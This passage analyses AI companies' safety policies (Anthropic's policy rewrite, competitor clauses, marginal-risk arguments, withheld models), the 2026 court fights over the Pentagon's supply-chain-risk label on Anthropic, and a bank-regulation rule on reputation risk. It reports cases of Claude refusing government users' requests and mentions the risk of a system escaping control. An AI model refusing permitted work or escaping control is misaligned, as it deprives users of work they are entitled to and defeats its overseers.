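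A better test is whether Anthropic had a milder option. The old policy already had an exception for careless rivals, so Anthropic could have kept the pledge and used the exception when needed. This suggests that the collective action problem was not the only reason for the rewrite. Karnofsky likewise said the change was mainly meant to correct design flaws. He thought keeping both plans would have left staff unsure which safety work to do first, and that invoking the exception at the last moment would have taught other companies to discard inconvenient commitments. His reasons are compatible with the policy's but differ in emphasis, and someone who read only the policy would have missed the more important reason.

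None of this establishes a pretext. Internal drafts from 2025 would be more informative, because they could show when staff began complaining about distorted risk assessments. Complaints made before the costly thresholds seemed near would support Karnofsky's account, while complaints that began only after someone had calculated the cost of a pause would support the commercial explanation.

### What a change log needs to contain

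Anthropic at least gave its reasons. Two other companies revised their frameworks while Stelling and colleagues were studying them, and neither clearly justified the passages it weakened. In February 2025, xAI committed to letting outside teams test its safeguards and to notifying law enforcement immediately in certain cases. By August, it had dropped the commitment to outside testing and said only that it "may" notify law enforcement. Google DeepMind removed an example that defined a substantial acceleration of AI research as a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate, and now refers to "historical rates". It also replaced the names of three internal councils with "appropriate governance function".

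Such edits could reflect experience, as when a company finds that an outside test was useless or that a number was wrong. Its internal practice may also be stricter than its public text. But Stelling and colleagues argue that without a log and a justification, outsiders cannot easily tell adaptation from weakening. This doubt is especially important, they say, when a company makes changes close to a major release. They cite Anthropic's rewrite as evidence that companies can explain their changes.

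A developer can explain a change without saying whether it made the rule stricter or looser. In its log for May 2026, Anthropic wrote that it had revised its threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons "to better track the threat model of concern". Readers have to compare version 3.0 with version 3.4 to find that the threshold moved in two directions. Version 3.0 covered weapons far more destructive than COVID-19, and version 3.4 also covers weapons about as destructive as COVID-19, which is stricter. But version 3.0 applied to a model that could "significantly help" an expert team, while version 3.4 applies to a model that can replace one of a small number of world-leading specialists, which may well be looser.

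The most useful addition to a log would be a list of the decisions that the new wording changes. Anthropic came close to providing one in July 2026, when it described a pattern of steady progress that would no longer cross its research threshold. A complete entry would state the old and new wording, the reason for the change, and whether any model already in use or in training would be treated differently. The last item would reveal when a company had rewritten a rule to suit a particular model.

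Anthropic also publishes a redline, a copy with the changes marked, for most of the recent versions, but its list of versions shows none for 3.0. A redline of a complete rewrite would cross out almost all the old text, so a table that matched each old duty to its replacement, or recorded that it had none, would be more useful. The section of OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* on how the company updates and approves the document is a natural place for the same requirement.

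### Proceeding because rivals do

An argument from marginal risk compares the risk if a developer releases a model with the risk if it does not. If several equally capable models are already available to anyone, releasing another may add almost no risk. This reasoning can be correct for each company and still lead to an outcome that none of them wanted.

Suppose three developers are each deciding whether to release a powerful model with weak safeguards. The first release creates a 4% annual chance of a catastrophe, and each later one adds half a percentage point. Each developer thinks the benefits of its own model would justify adding up to one percentage point of risk. If each expects the other two to release, it calculates that its own release adds half a point, so all three release and the total risk is 5%. If each expects the others to wait, it calculates that its own release would add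 four points, so all three wait.

In this version, a credible agreement to wait would remove the whole risk. Karnofsky thinks the real situation is different because some competitors would treat a rival's pause as an opportunity. If one of the three will release its model regardless, the other two can only reduce the total risk from 5% to 4% by waiting, and they give up the benefits of their models and their influence over the field. The disagreement about competitor clauses is therefore largely about whether such a company exists and how close it is to catching up.

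Marginal reasoning can also let total risk rise gradually. If a developer may release any model that increases the existing risk by no more than a tenth, twenty releases could raise a 1% annual chance of a catastrophe to 1% × 1.1²⁰, or about 6.7%. Each release passes the test because it is compared with a baseline that earlier releases have raised.

Some frameworks have a similar weakness. In the version of Meta's framework that Stelling and colleagues examined, the threshold applies only if a model "would uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so it would cover neither of two models that could both do so. Google DeepMind's revised framework also allows the company to consider marginal risk relative to competitors when deciding on a release. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Stelling and colleagues cite, makes the opposing point that fixed thresholds could put a careful company at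 a disadvantage.

The argument works better for some dangers than for others. A criminal who wants a model's help with a weapon needs only one model, so a second with the same abilities may add little risk. But if two companies each have a 1% chance that their own system will escape control and cause a disaster, and the chances are independent, the chance of at least one disaster is 1.99%. The second company has nearly doubled the risk, and the existence of its rival's system doesn't excuse this.

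### What the companies promise in return

Anthropic's policy defines marginal risk analysis in terms of risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". Calling these risks unavoidable assumes that nothing Anthropic does will change what its rivals do, which is one of the points in dispute. But the policy also requires the company to admit when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if it thinks they add little to the total. In the three-developer example, a company would have to disclose the 5% as well as its own half a percentage point.

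If Anthropic decides that the industry-wide risk from systems like its own is high, and partly relies on marginal risk to justify continuing, its risk report must also cover:

- how its models and protections compare with those of competitors
- how that comparison affected its assessment
- what benefits come from continuing
- what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation

A company's duty to describe its advocacy helps outsiders judge whether its stated reasons are sincere. A company that would stop if its rivals also stopped should welcome a rule that binds them all. If it lobbied against every such rule, its explanation would look doubtful, although it might have had honest objections to the details. Consistent support for a burdensome rule would make its explanation more credible.

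Anthropic's board and Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve any risk report that relies heavily on marginal risk, but this rule has two gaps. First, Anthropic itself decides whether the industry-wide risk is high and whether the marginal risk argument is important enough to need approval. Second, risk reports follow their own schedule, so the board and the Trust may approve a report after the model has gone on sale. thezvi would require their approval for any substantial increase in capabilities, which would close the first gap.

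Anthropic also promises to delay in two situations. The first is when it has or will soon have a model above the research threshold, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it. It will then wait until it can make a strong case that the risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. The second is when all the competitors with such models have strong protections, in which case it will wait until its own are at least as good. thezvi notes that these promises leave out the most likely situation, in which a close competitor has weaker protections. For that case, the current policy says only that Anthropic would "strongly consider" a pause. The company also concedes that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in.

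OpenAI adopted its own clause on rivals' releases in April 2025. It had previously said that it would release nothing above "medium" risk. According to Fortune (2025), the new framework allowed "high risk" models with appropriate precautions, and OpenAI would consider releasing a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one. To use the clause, OpenAI must confirm that the rival's release has happened, judge that weaker safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, publicly acknowledge the change, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

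OpenAI's clause is easier to check in one respect, because a rival's release is a public event, whereas Anthropic's argument can rest on a forecast. But being more protective than a rival is a low standard if the rival has almost no protections. The companies also differ on who must agree. At OpenAI, the leadership decides and a board committee can reverse the decision, as Stelling and colleagues describe, so the directors must intervene to stop a release. At Anthropic, the directors and the Trust must approve if the marginal argument is important enough.

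### Withholding a model

Safety and commercial interest seem to conflict when a company refuses to sell a model it spent heavily to build. Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, and OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September, both citing safety reasons. The rival explanations are that the company lacks the computers to serve everyone, that calling a model too dangerous to sell is good advertising, or that alarm will help the company shape regulation.

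These explanations can be true together. A model may be dangerous, expensive to run and excellent publicity. They do, however, lead to different expectations about what the company will do next:

| Explanation | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | The company chooses users by how far it can trust them, and names the test results that would allow wider access | It sells another model with the same dangerous abilities and no better safeguards |
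| Capacity | Access widens when new computers arrive, with no change in safeguards | The company has idle computers, or also refuses customers who would use the model very little |
| Marketing | The company makes dramatic claims but gives outsiders no means of testing them | Independent testers confirm the danger, including details that embarrass the company |
| Influence over regulation | The company proposes rules that burden its rivals more than itself | It supports rules that would restrict its own best models most |

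The size of a restriction can help show whether a developer is limiting access because of capacity or safety. Suppose a company can handle two million requests a day for a new model and expects five million if it opens access to everyone. A shortage of computers would explain a limit of two million. If the company allows only 200,000, the shortage does not explain why it leaves capacity for 1.8 million unused. The company could also have reduced demand by charging a high price, without choosing among customers.

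How the company uses the model internally is also evidence, but what it shows depends on the danger the company cites. A company worried that criminals will use the model to break into computers can sensibly let its own staff use it. Unrestricted internal use would be hard to reconcile with a stated fear that the model will ignore its instructions.

Anthropic's earlier policies offer some evidence about why it restricted Mythos Preview in April 2026. In version 2.2, from May 2025, Anthropic listed advanced hacking as a capability that might need stronger safeguards, and said it would consider tiered access or phased releases for models that had it. A restriction based on fear of hacking would match an option the company had described eleven months earlier, which makes it less likely that the company invented this reason to cover a shortage of computers. However, Anthropic had dropped the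 hacking category from version 3.0 in February 2026, as thezvi points out. The policy in force in April therefore contained no hacking threshold that could have required the restriction, and outsiders had no published standard to check it against.

For GPT-6.1 Astra, the most useful records would be the dated reports that OpenAI's internal advisory group reviews, and the group's recommendation. If the group recommended against release before anyone raised a shortage of computers, the safety explanation would be much stronger. If OpenAI's leadership shelved the model before asking for the reports, the explanation would be weaker, though the danger could still be real.

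The eventual release will also help show why a company withheld a model. If the reason was safety, the company should be able to say what it has fixed and show new test results. If it releases the same model with the same safeguards a week after opening a data centre, a shortage of computing capacity becomes the better explanation. A rival's release in the meantime would make the company's motive harder to judge, because the company could then honestly argue that its own model adds little risk.

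| Decision | Stated reason | Rival explanation | Available evidence | Missing evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic drops its pledge to pause | A pause by one company could make the world less safe, and the old policy distorted risk assessment | The pledge was about to become expensive | Both policies, Karnofsky's defence and the dates | Internal drafts and cost estimates from 2025 |
| Anthropic and OpenAI adopt competitor clauses | Restraint by one company achieves little if others go ahead | The companies want to keep pace commercially | The conditions attached to each clause | Internal forecasts of what rivals would do |
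| Anthropic restricts Mythos Preview | Safety | Capacity, marketing or influence over regulation | The 2025 plan for tiered access, and the removal of the hacking category in 2026 | Capacity forecasts and the criteria for choosing users |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | Safety | Capacity, marketing or influence over regulation | OpenAI's published review procedure | The dated reports, the advisory group's recommendation and capacity forecasts |

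## How two courts judged the Pentagon's risk label on Anthropic

Outsiders who doubt an AI developer's reasons can rarely see its internal records, but a court can order a government agency to produce its records. In 2026, two US courts examined why the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk", which can shut a company out of defence contracts. In August, a judge in California found that officials had used the label to punish Anthropic for criticising them. A month later, an appeals court in Washington upheld the same label under a different law.

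### From a contract dispute to two lawsuits

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The terms of use prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without human control. With those restrictions in place, the Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 it also signed an agreement worth up to $200 million with the company.

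That autumn the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, asked for new terms allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that existing law had not anticipated the surveillance AI makes possible. Secretary of War Pete Hegseth called these concerns "understandable" but refused to let any supplier hold a veto over the military. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

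| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 24 February | Hegseth gives Anthropic until 27 February to accept the new terms. Otherwise he will label it a supply chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions |
| 26 February | Amodei publicly refuses |
| 27 February | President Trump orders all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth orders the label and forbids military contractors to do any business with the company |
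| 2 March | Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, writes a four-page memo on the risk |
| 3 March | Hegseth signs the formal designation |
| 4 March | Michael emails Amodei that the two sides are "very close" to a deal. Anthropic receives the designation letter |
| 9 March | Anthropic sues in two courts |

Anthropic needed two lawsuits because Hegseth had relied on two statutes. It challenged the designation under the first, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, before Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco. The second was the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, or 41 U.S.C. § 4713. Only the federal appeals court known as the D.C. Circuit can hear challenges under that Act, as CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) explains. (CCIA is a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in the case.)

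Lin blocked the government's measures on 26 March while the case continued, but on 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation under the 2018 Act. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes a passage in which the D.C. Circuit judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against court control over how the Pentagon obtains AI during a war.

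### The signs that persuaded Judge Lin

Lin ruled on 27 August without a trial, which a judge may do only if the parties do not genuinely dispute the facts that matter. Michael's memo was the Pentagon's entire analysis of the risk. In it, he wrote that a manageable negotiation had become an unacceptable threat because Anthropic had insisted on its restrictions, asked for "an approval role" in operations, behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press", and questioned a military use of Claude that its contract allowed.

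Lin treated the passages about the press as direct evidence that Anthropic's speech had motivated the designation. But the memo also supports the government's case, because Michael's first two reasons concern the contract. He later explained the second by saying that Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon in December to call them in real time if it needed an exception to a restriction. A commander could reasonably object to having to make such a call. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other role in operations. As for the fourth reason, Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that the company did not object to the use in question.

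Hegseth's proposal to force Anthropic to supply the Pentagon was another sign. Lin reasoned that he could not have thought the company essential to national security and, a few days later, a threat to it. The proposal is strong evidence that the Pentagon did not fear sabotage, since nobody would force a company they suspected of sabotage to supply the military. It is much weaker evidence that the Pentagon did not fear Claude would refuse certain tasks, because it could need a tool and still worry about the restrictions on it.

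Officials also kept working with the company. Michael sent his "very close" email the day after Hegseth signed the designation. In April, senior White House officials discussed collaborating on Anthropic's new Mythos model, and news outlets reported that the National Security Agency had begun using it. The government submitted no evidence explaining why it would seek such projects with a company it considered an intolerable risk.

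Michael's memo was also wrong about the technology. He feared that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Anthropic submitted evidence, which the government did not dispute, that it cannot see, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon has installed it. To update Claude, Anthropic must train a replacement, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before the Pentagon approves it. The government then dropped its original claim and argued that a future model might contain hidden flaws. It conceded that this risk was no greater for Claude than for any other AI model whose workings are hard to inspect.

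The mistake may have been honest, but Anthropic learned the factual basis for the designation only after it sued. Lin concluded that with earlier notice, the company could easily have corrected the misunderstanding. She also found no emergency that justified skipping notice, partly because the Pentagon decides when to install any new model.

The measures didn't fit the stated danger either. Trump's order covered agencies with no role in national security, and Hegseth's order covered contractors' non-military business. The government conceded that Hegseth had no legal authority for that part of his order. Under § 3252, he also had to determine that less intrusive measures were not reasonably available and tell Congress which ones he had considered. He did not discuss any in his letters to Congress.

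### Would the Pentagon have acted anyway?

Once Lin had found that Anthropic's speech was a substantial motive, the government had to prove that it would have taken the same measures without that speech. Its lawyers argued that the Pentagon would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused the terms quietly. They pointed out that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years, and that officials acted only when it rejected the contract. They also argued that an administration that wanted to punish speech would not have kept negotiating.

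Lin rejected this argument for two main reasons. Anthropic's restrictions had been in force for two years while the Pentagon praised its work and cleared it for secret projects. The government had also told the court that it feared hidden changes to Claude whatever the contract allowed, so accepting the terms would not have removed that fear. Lin thought the continued talks showed two separate efforts, one to reach a deal and one to punish the company in public.

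The meeting on 24 February is the government's best evidence on this point. Hegseth threatened the designation two days before Amodei's public refusal, and the threat depended on whether Anthropic accepted the contract terms, not on whether it kept quiet. Lin replied that the dispute had already reached the press. The ultimatum also creates a problem for the government, because it implies that signing a contract would have removed the risk. That makes sense if the risk came from the restrictions, but not if it was secret sabotage.

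Anthropic won four of its five claims, as Mondaq summarises:

| Claim | Result |
|---|---|
| The government retaliated against protected speech | Anthropic won |
| The government gave no notice or chance to respond | Anthropic won |
| The Pentagon exceeded § 3252 and acted arbitrarily | Anthropic won |
| Other agencies unlawfully ended their use of Claude | Anthropic won against eight agencies, but not against those that had taken only interim steps |
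| The president exceeded his constitutional powers | Anthropic lost |

None of this obliged the Pentagon to use Claude. MeriTalk reports that by June the department had completed about two-thirds of its move to other suppliers.

### Why the D.C. Circuit upheld the label

On 25 September the D.C. Circuit ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion, and Judge Neomi Rao joined it. They found "ample support" for the Pentagon's conclusion that using Claude in its systems posed a risk covered by the 2018 Act, according to *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026). They noted that Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, which had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. Anthropic and the Pentagon had also disagreed about whether the contract allowed Claude's use in a military operation then under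 way.

The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), which criticises the ruling, describes two further grounds for it. The first was that Anthropic could influence how Claude behaved, because it had trained the model and could in theory supply updates, although the government no longer claimed that it could alter an installed model. The majority also gave weight to Anthropic's concerns about the Pentagon's "AI-first" strategy.

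This danger differs from the one at the centre of Michael's memo. A model that refuses an order during a battle could lead to deaths even if its developer acted openly and with good intentions. The think tank AFPI, the only outside group to file a brief for the government in the D.C. Circuit, argued that a company cannot embed itself in military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations".

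Anthropic answered that the 2018 Act does not cover this kind of dispute. In its April brief, quoted in MLex's *Anthropic tells DC Circuit Trump administration violated constitutional rights* (2026), the company wrote that Hegseth "did not discover malicious code, hidden access, or covert ties to a foreign adversary". It argued that the Pentagon could buy another model if it disliked the restrictions.

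The legal argument depended on the meaning of "manipulate". The Act covers people who might sabotage a system, maliciously add a function to it, take data from it "or otherwise manipulate" it. Anthropic argued that "manipulate" takes its meaning from the hostile acts listed before it. The majority defined it as skilfully arranging, operating or controlling something, whatever the motive. CCIA quotes the judges as writing that the relevant question was "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it".

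The majority also accepted Hegseth's finding that an immediate designation was the only reasonable option. It held that Anthropic had received prompt notice and a fair chance to respond. In the judges' view, the war with Iran, which had begun within days of the dispute, justified designating the company before hearing from it. The Pentagon's continued use of Claude and its later work with Anthropic, which they considered limited, did not change their conclusion.

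The judges agreed that Anthropic had engaged in protected speech and that the designation had harmed the company. But they found "no causal connection" between the two. In their view, the Pentagon acted because Anthropic had refused a contract term that the department considered essential.

### Judge Henderson's dissent

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented on the meaning of the statute. She read the same list of verbs, together with the Act's history, as covering "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means", a description that does not fit a company that openly states its terms.

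Her main objection was that the majority's definition covers too much. She wrote that under it, any contractor that can and will enforce a restriction the Pentagon finds unreasonable becomes "not only a risk but a certainty". Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer adds the example of a cloud provider that says it will cut off a customer who doesn't pay. If such ordinary terms count as manipulation, the definition no longer separates dangerous suppliers from the rest, and the Pentagon is almost entirely free to choose whom to label.

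One practical argument for the majority's reading is that a soldier whose software stops working faces the same danger whether the supplier is a spy or a conscientious company, and proving a supplier's intentions can take longer than a war allows. But the Pentagon can already avoid open restrictions by refusing to buy the product. Hidden sabotage is harder to avoid because the buyer doesn't know about it. This supports Henderson's view that Congress reserved the special power for deception. That support is lost if the product is part of another contractor's system, where ordinary purchasing rules may not cover it. The government did raise subcontractors in the California case, but Lin noted that Michael's memo had not mentioned them.

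CCIA says that Henderson's dissent focused entirely on the statutory definition, so only Lin found that the Pentagon had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech.

### Where the rulings conflict and where they do not

Much of the divergence comes from differences in what the two courts had to decide:

| | Judge Lin | D.C. Circuit majority |
|---|---|---|
| Statutory wording | An "adversary" who may sabotage or "otherwise subvert" a system | A person who may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a system |
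| Actions under review | Trump's order, Hegseth's order and the formal designation | The designation under the 2018 Act |
| Main danger considered | Secret sabotage | Anthropic's control over what Claude will do |
| Deference | Even "maximum deference" could not fill a gap in the evidence | National-security assessments call for "more deference" |
| Speech as a cause | A substantial motive | No causal connection |

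Both courts could be right about the statutes. The D.C. Circuit distinguished Lin's ruling because § 3252 is worded differently. A company that openly refuses two uses of its product is hardly an adversary subverting a system, but it might still "manipulate" one in the majority's broad sense.

The two courts disagreed about motive partly because they reviewed different actions. Lin considered Trump's and Hegseth's orders as well as the formal designation, and the orders contained the most hostile language. In his, Hegseth accused Anthropic of "a master class in arrogance and betrayal". Officials might have banned the company across the government to punish it, but designated it a risk because of the contract. That would reduce the conflict between the rulings but not remove it, because Lin found retaliation in the designation too, and Hegseth had made the designation under both statutes on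 the same day.

A court that defers to an agency does not replace the agency's judgement with its own. Suppose a judge thinks there is a 5% chance that Claude's restrictions will obstruct a vital operation, while the Secretary of War puts it at 40%. A deferential judge asks only whether the evidence could reasonably support the Secretary's view. The D.C. majority gave a constitutional reason for this approach, writing that the president and the Secretary of War "must determine how best to balance the competing risks".

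Judges have good reasons to defer to officials on the size of a military risk, since officials know more about operations and voters can hold the president responsible. Those reasons are much weaker when the question is why an official acted. Judges regularly infer motives from documents and dates, and an official accused of hiding a motive has a stake in the answer. Judges also have less reason to defer on technical facts outside the Pentagon's expertise. Michael was wrong about Anthropic's access to installed models, and neither court relied on that part of his memo.

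Even allowing for these differences, the courts disagreed about some of the evidence. One important refusal by Claude occurred in 2025 at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Lin gave it little weight because the agency was using the ordinary commercial version and Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the D.C. majority relied on refusals even though Anthropic had later resolved them. The courts also drew opposite conclusions about urgency and the government's continued dealings with the company.

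The two courts disagreed most sharply about what caused the designation, and neither treated it as a close question. Lin thought no reasonable factfinder could side with the government, while the D.C. majority saw no link to speech at all. Politics may have played a part, but the votes do not fit a simple pattern. Trump appointed both judges in the majority, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*, but Henderson sat on the same panel when it ruled against Anthropic in April.

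### A plausible risk and the actual reason

On 20 November, the day after Anthropic's shares began trading, Michael told CNBC that the company was "definitely" a supply chain risk and that an appeals court had "confirmed" it. Freedom Bunker's *Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes him blaming the company's terms of service, which he said ruled out battlefield management and weapons development.

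The court confirmed only that the evidence could support the Pentagon's conclusion under a definition that requires no bad intent. It could make that finding without deciding whether the risk was the reason for the designation.

The D.C. majority did consider the Pentagon's motive in ruling on the speech claim, and it ruled out retaliation. That leaves at least two explanations. The Pentagon may have sincerely feared Claude's restrictions, or Hegseth may have used the label mainly as leverage to get the contract he wanted. His ultimatum fits the second explanation, as does the email about a deal that Michael sent the day after the designation. The Pentagon's later effort to replace Claude fits it less well, although a negotiator may carry out a threat to make the next one credible.

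In November, Michael emphasised the terms of service, which he had already cited in his March memo. The case now depends more on them, because his other March warnings, about hidden access and mid-operation tampering, no longer support it. The government had also cited a leaked memo in which Amodei criticised the Pentagon, but the press published it on 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, and Lin found no sign that officials had known about it earlier.

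Comparing Anthropic with another supplier would help to establish the Pentagon's motive. Suppose a second AI company had refused the same terms without speaking to the press. The government's explanation would be much stronger if the Pentagon had labelled that company too, and Anthropic's would be much stronger if the Pentagon had only taken its business elsewhere. There may be no such company, because Hegseth told Anthropic that other suppliers had never raised its concerns. Those suppliers are good comparisons for testing the fear of sabotage, because their models are equally hard to inspect and the Pentagon did not label them, but they are of little use for testing the contract explanation, because they had not refused the terms.

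Lin accepted that the Pentagon could choose a different supplier because of Claude's restrictions, and she did not find that the restrictions were harmless to military operations. Someone who thinks they are dangerous can therefore agree with her that officials broke the law.

### The petition for a rehearing

On 13 October Anthropic asked either the same three D.C. Circuit judges or the full court to reconsider. The company argued that the ruling gives the Secretary of War "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and conflicts with precedent and Lin's decision, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The administration opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raised no legal question of broad significance, as Foretek (2026) reported for the legal news service Law360.

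On 20 November, while the petition was still pending, Morse predicted that the full court would probably take the case (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). He based this on three major cases since 2018 in which the full court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive. That is a small sample, and full courts seldom grant such petitions. On 2 December, the same court declined to revisit a ruling that let the administration expand fast-track deportations (Lotshaw, *DC Circ. Won't Rehear Expedited Removal Case*, 2026). That dispute involved different facts, so it is only weak evidence about Anthropic's chances.

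As long as the September ruling stands, Lin's decision gives contractors limited protection. A contract that incorporates the 2018 Act may require them to report where they use Claude in government work, and to stop using it there if the Pentagon tells them to.

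## When to narrow or remove a qualitative factor

Judge Henderson warned that a broad definition of risk lets officials label as a risk almost any contractor whose terms they dislike. One remedy is to bar officials from using a factor that is so easy to apply too broadly. US bank regulators did this in 2026 with "reputation risk", the danger that bad publicity will harm a bank.

### How examiners used reputation risk

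Government examiners inspect American banks and rate their condition. Some work for the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, and others for the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and supervises many state banks. In 1995 the OCC began to organise its examinations around nine kinds of risk, including credit risk (the danger that borrowers will not repay) and reputation risk.

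The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, also adopted the factor that year. It defined reputation risk as the potential for negative publicity, "whether true or not", to make a bank lose customers or revenue or face expensive lawsuits, according to its *Prohibition on Use of Reputation Risk or Other Supervisory Tools* (2026).

An examiner who finds a problem can issue a "matter requiring attention", which tells the bank's board to correct it. About 17% of those issued by the OCC since 2016 list reputation as a concern, but only 1.25% list it as the main one, according to the OCC and FDIC's *Prohibition on the Use of Reputation Risk by Regulators*, which sets out their new rule. Most of these also list other risks. Examiners could apply pressure informally too, for instance by remarking that a gun dealer's account might embarrass the bank. If the bank then closed the account, the dealer might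 never learn that an examiner was involved.

### What the 2026 rule forbids

The OCC and FDIC's rule, issued on 7 April, took effect on 9 June, according to Goodwin's *FDIC and OCC Issue Final Rule Prohibiting Use of Reputation Risk* (2026). The rule defines reputation risk as any risk that a bank's conduct could harm public perception of it "for reasons not clearly and directly related to the financial or operational condition" of the bank. Examiners may therefore still act if customers might leave because they think the bank is insolvent or fear that a cyberattack will interrupt its services, but not because the public might dislike the bank's other customers.

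The agencies may no longer:

- criticise or penalise a bank over reputation risk, even in conversation
- press a bank to accept, drop or change its terms for a customer or supplier because of reputation risk
- press it to do so because of someone's political or religious views or protected speech, or "solely" because a lawful business is politically unpopular
- act against a bank in order to punish or discourage such views, speech or, for political reasons, lawful business

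Some commenters wanted the agencies to delete "solely" because the word might let examiners consider a business's unpopularity alongside other risks. The agencies kept it so that examiners could still raise concerns about financial risks at an unpopular business. They said they would consider whether decisions made for mixed motives evaded the rule.

The Federal Reserve stopped using reputation risk in examinations in June 2025 and proposed its own binding rule in February 2026. Comments were due by 27 April, according to Winthrop's *OCC and FDIC codify the prohibition on the use of reputation risk* (2026). The Federal Reserve (2026) lists no final rule among its new rules for November, and there was no sign of one by early December. The proposal keeps the 1995 definition of reputation risk, so it would ban a factor defined by the losses it could cause. Examiners could still address those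 losses under another heading, such as legal or liquidity risk.

### Could examiners measure it consistently?

The agencies first argue that examiners could not apply the factor consistently, because nobody had explained how to measure it. The OCC tested this by using software to score its examiners' writing from 0 to 1, with higher scores for more subjective wording. Matters requiring attention averaged 0.43 if they mentioned reputation and 0.33 if they didn't. In other supervisory texts, the averages were 0.41 and 0.28.

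These scores describe the examiners' language, not how much the examiners disagreed. Two examiners could agree or disagree whether their wording was emotive or dry. A noise audit of examiners' ratings would have tested the claim directly, but the agencies cite none.

In the OCC's records, the share of matters requiring attention that listed reputation rose from 2.8% in 2016 to 25.5% in 2017. This probably reflects a change in how examiners applied or recorded the factor, since nothing suggests that banks' publicity worsened that much in a year. The Federal Reserve reports much lower figures, from 1.5% to 4.6% depending on the type of institution, but they are not comparable with the OCC's because the Federal Reserve searched for the word "reputation" and says it added ten yearly percentages together.

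The claim is plausible on the whole, and the critics did little to rebut it. One commenter said reputation risk could be measured accurately, but the agencies said the commenter offered no method they could use.

### Did it predict bank failure?

The OCC also found that its reputation ratings did not help predict which banks would fail once its statistical models accounted for the banks' CAMELS ratings (capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk). Matters requiring attention that mentioned reputation did not predict failure either.

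This is the agencies' strongest evidence, but it has three weaknesses. First, an examiner who sees a scandal may lower the bank's management rating as well as its reputation rating. The reputation rating would then add nothing to the model, even if it had given the first warning.

Second, a warning can look useless because it prevented the failures it predicted. In a hypothetical example, examiners flag 100 banks, ten of which would otherwise fail, and persuade eight of those ten to fix their problems. Two of the 100 then fail. If 20 of 1,000 unflagged banks also fail, both groups have a failure rate of 2%, and the flag appears to have no predictive value even though eight more flagged banks would have failed without it.

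Third, banks can lose a lot of money without failing. Wells Fargo's staff opened millions of accounts without customers' permission, and in 2020 the bank agreed to pay $3 billion to settle federal investigations. A study of bank failures would not count that loss. However, the conduct was illegal and examiners can still act on it under the new rule, so the case does not show that they need a separate reputation factor.

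Critics think the distinction between reputation and financial condition is artificial. Todd Baker of Columbia University says in American Banker's *Reputational risk rule shows why subjectivity is so hard to ban* that "any type of scandal is dangerous to a bank", especially if it suggests financial trouble or incompetent management. When some commenters cited the bank failures of spring 2023, the agencies replied that the public had lost confidence in those banks' finances, which the rule lets examiners consider. According to Mondaq's *FDIC, OCC Adopt Debanking Final Rule*, the FDIC's chairman accepted that many institutions had failed through a loss of confidence, but said that reputation risk added little to the traditional risk categories.

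The two sides are therefore partly arguing about a definition. If every scandal that threatens a bank's finances counts as financial risk, what remains under "reputation risk" will rarely bring down a bank. The OCC's statistics are more informative, because the OCC tested ratings that examiners gave before the agencies narrowed the definition. It acknowledges that no such analysis could remove all concern about losing useful warnings.

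### Was it a pretext?

Comptroller Jonathan Gould, who heads the OCC, said regulators and banks had "too often" used reputation risk as a pretext. The rule cites congressional staff reports about Operation Choke Point, a Justice Department campaign that began in 2013, and about later pressure on banks to drop cryptocurrency companies. In its economic analysis, the OCC is more cautious, saying the evidence suggests "isolated episodes" of alleged pressure.

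The rule also cites a 2025 study by Kunal Sachdeva and colleagues, who found that a few banks under pressure from regulators had reduced lending to controversial businesses or ended their relationships with them. The businesses generally obtained credit from other banks on similar terms. The study is evidence that pressure changed banks' behaviour, but the regulators may have sincerely believed that the businesses were risky.

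Several commenters said the agencies had not shown that concerns about reputation had caused banks to close accounts. The agencies answered that the potential for misuse was reason enough to remove the factor. That potential can justify removal as a precaution, but it does not establish how often anyone used reputation risk as a pretext. The FDIC says it has no data to count such cases.

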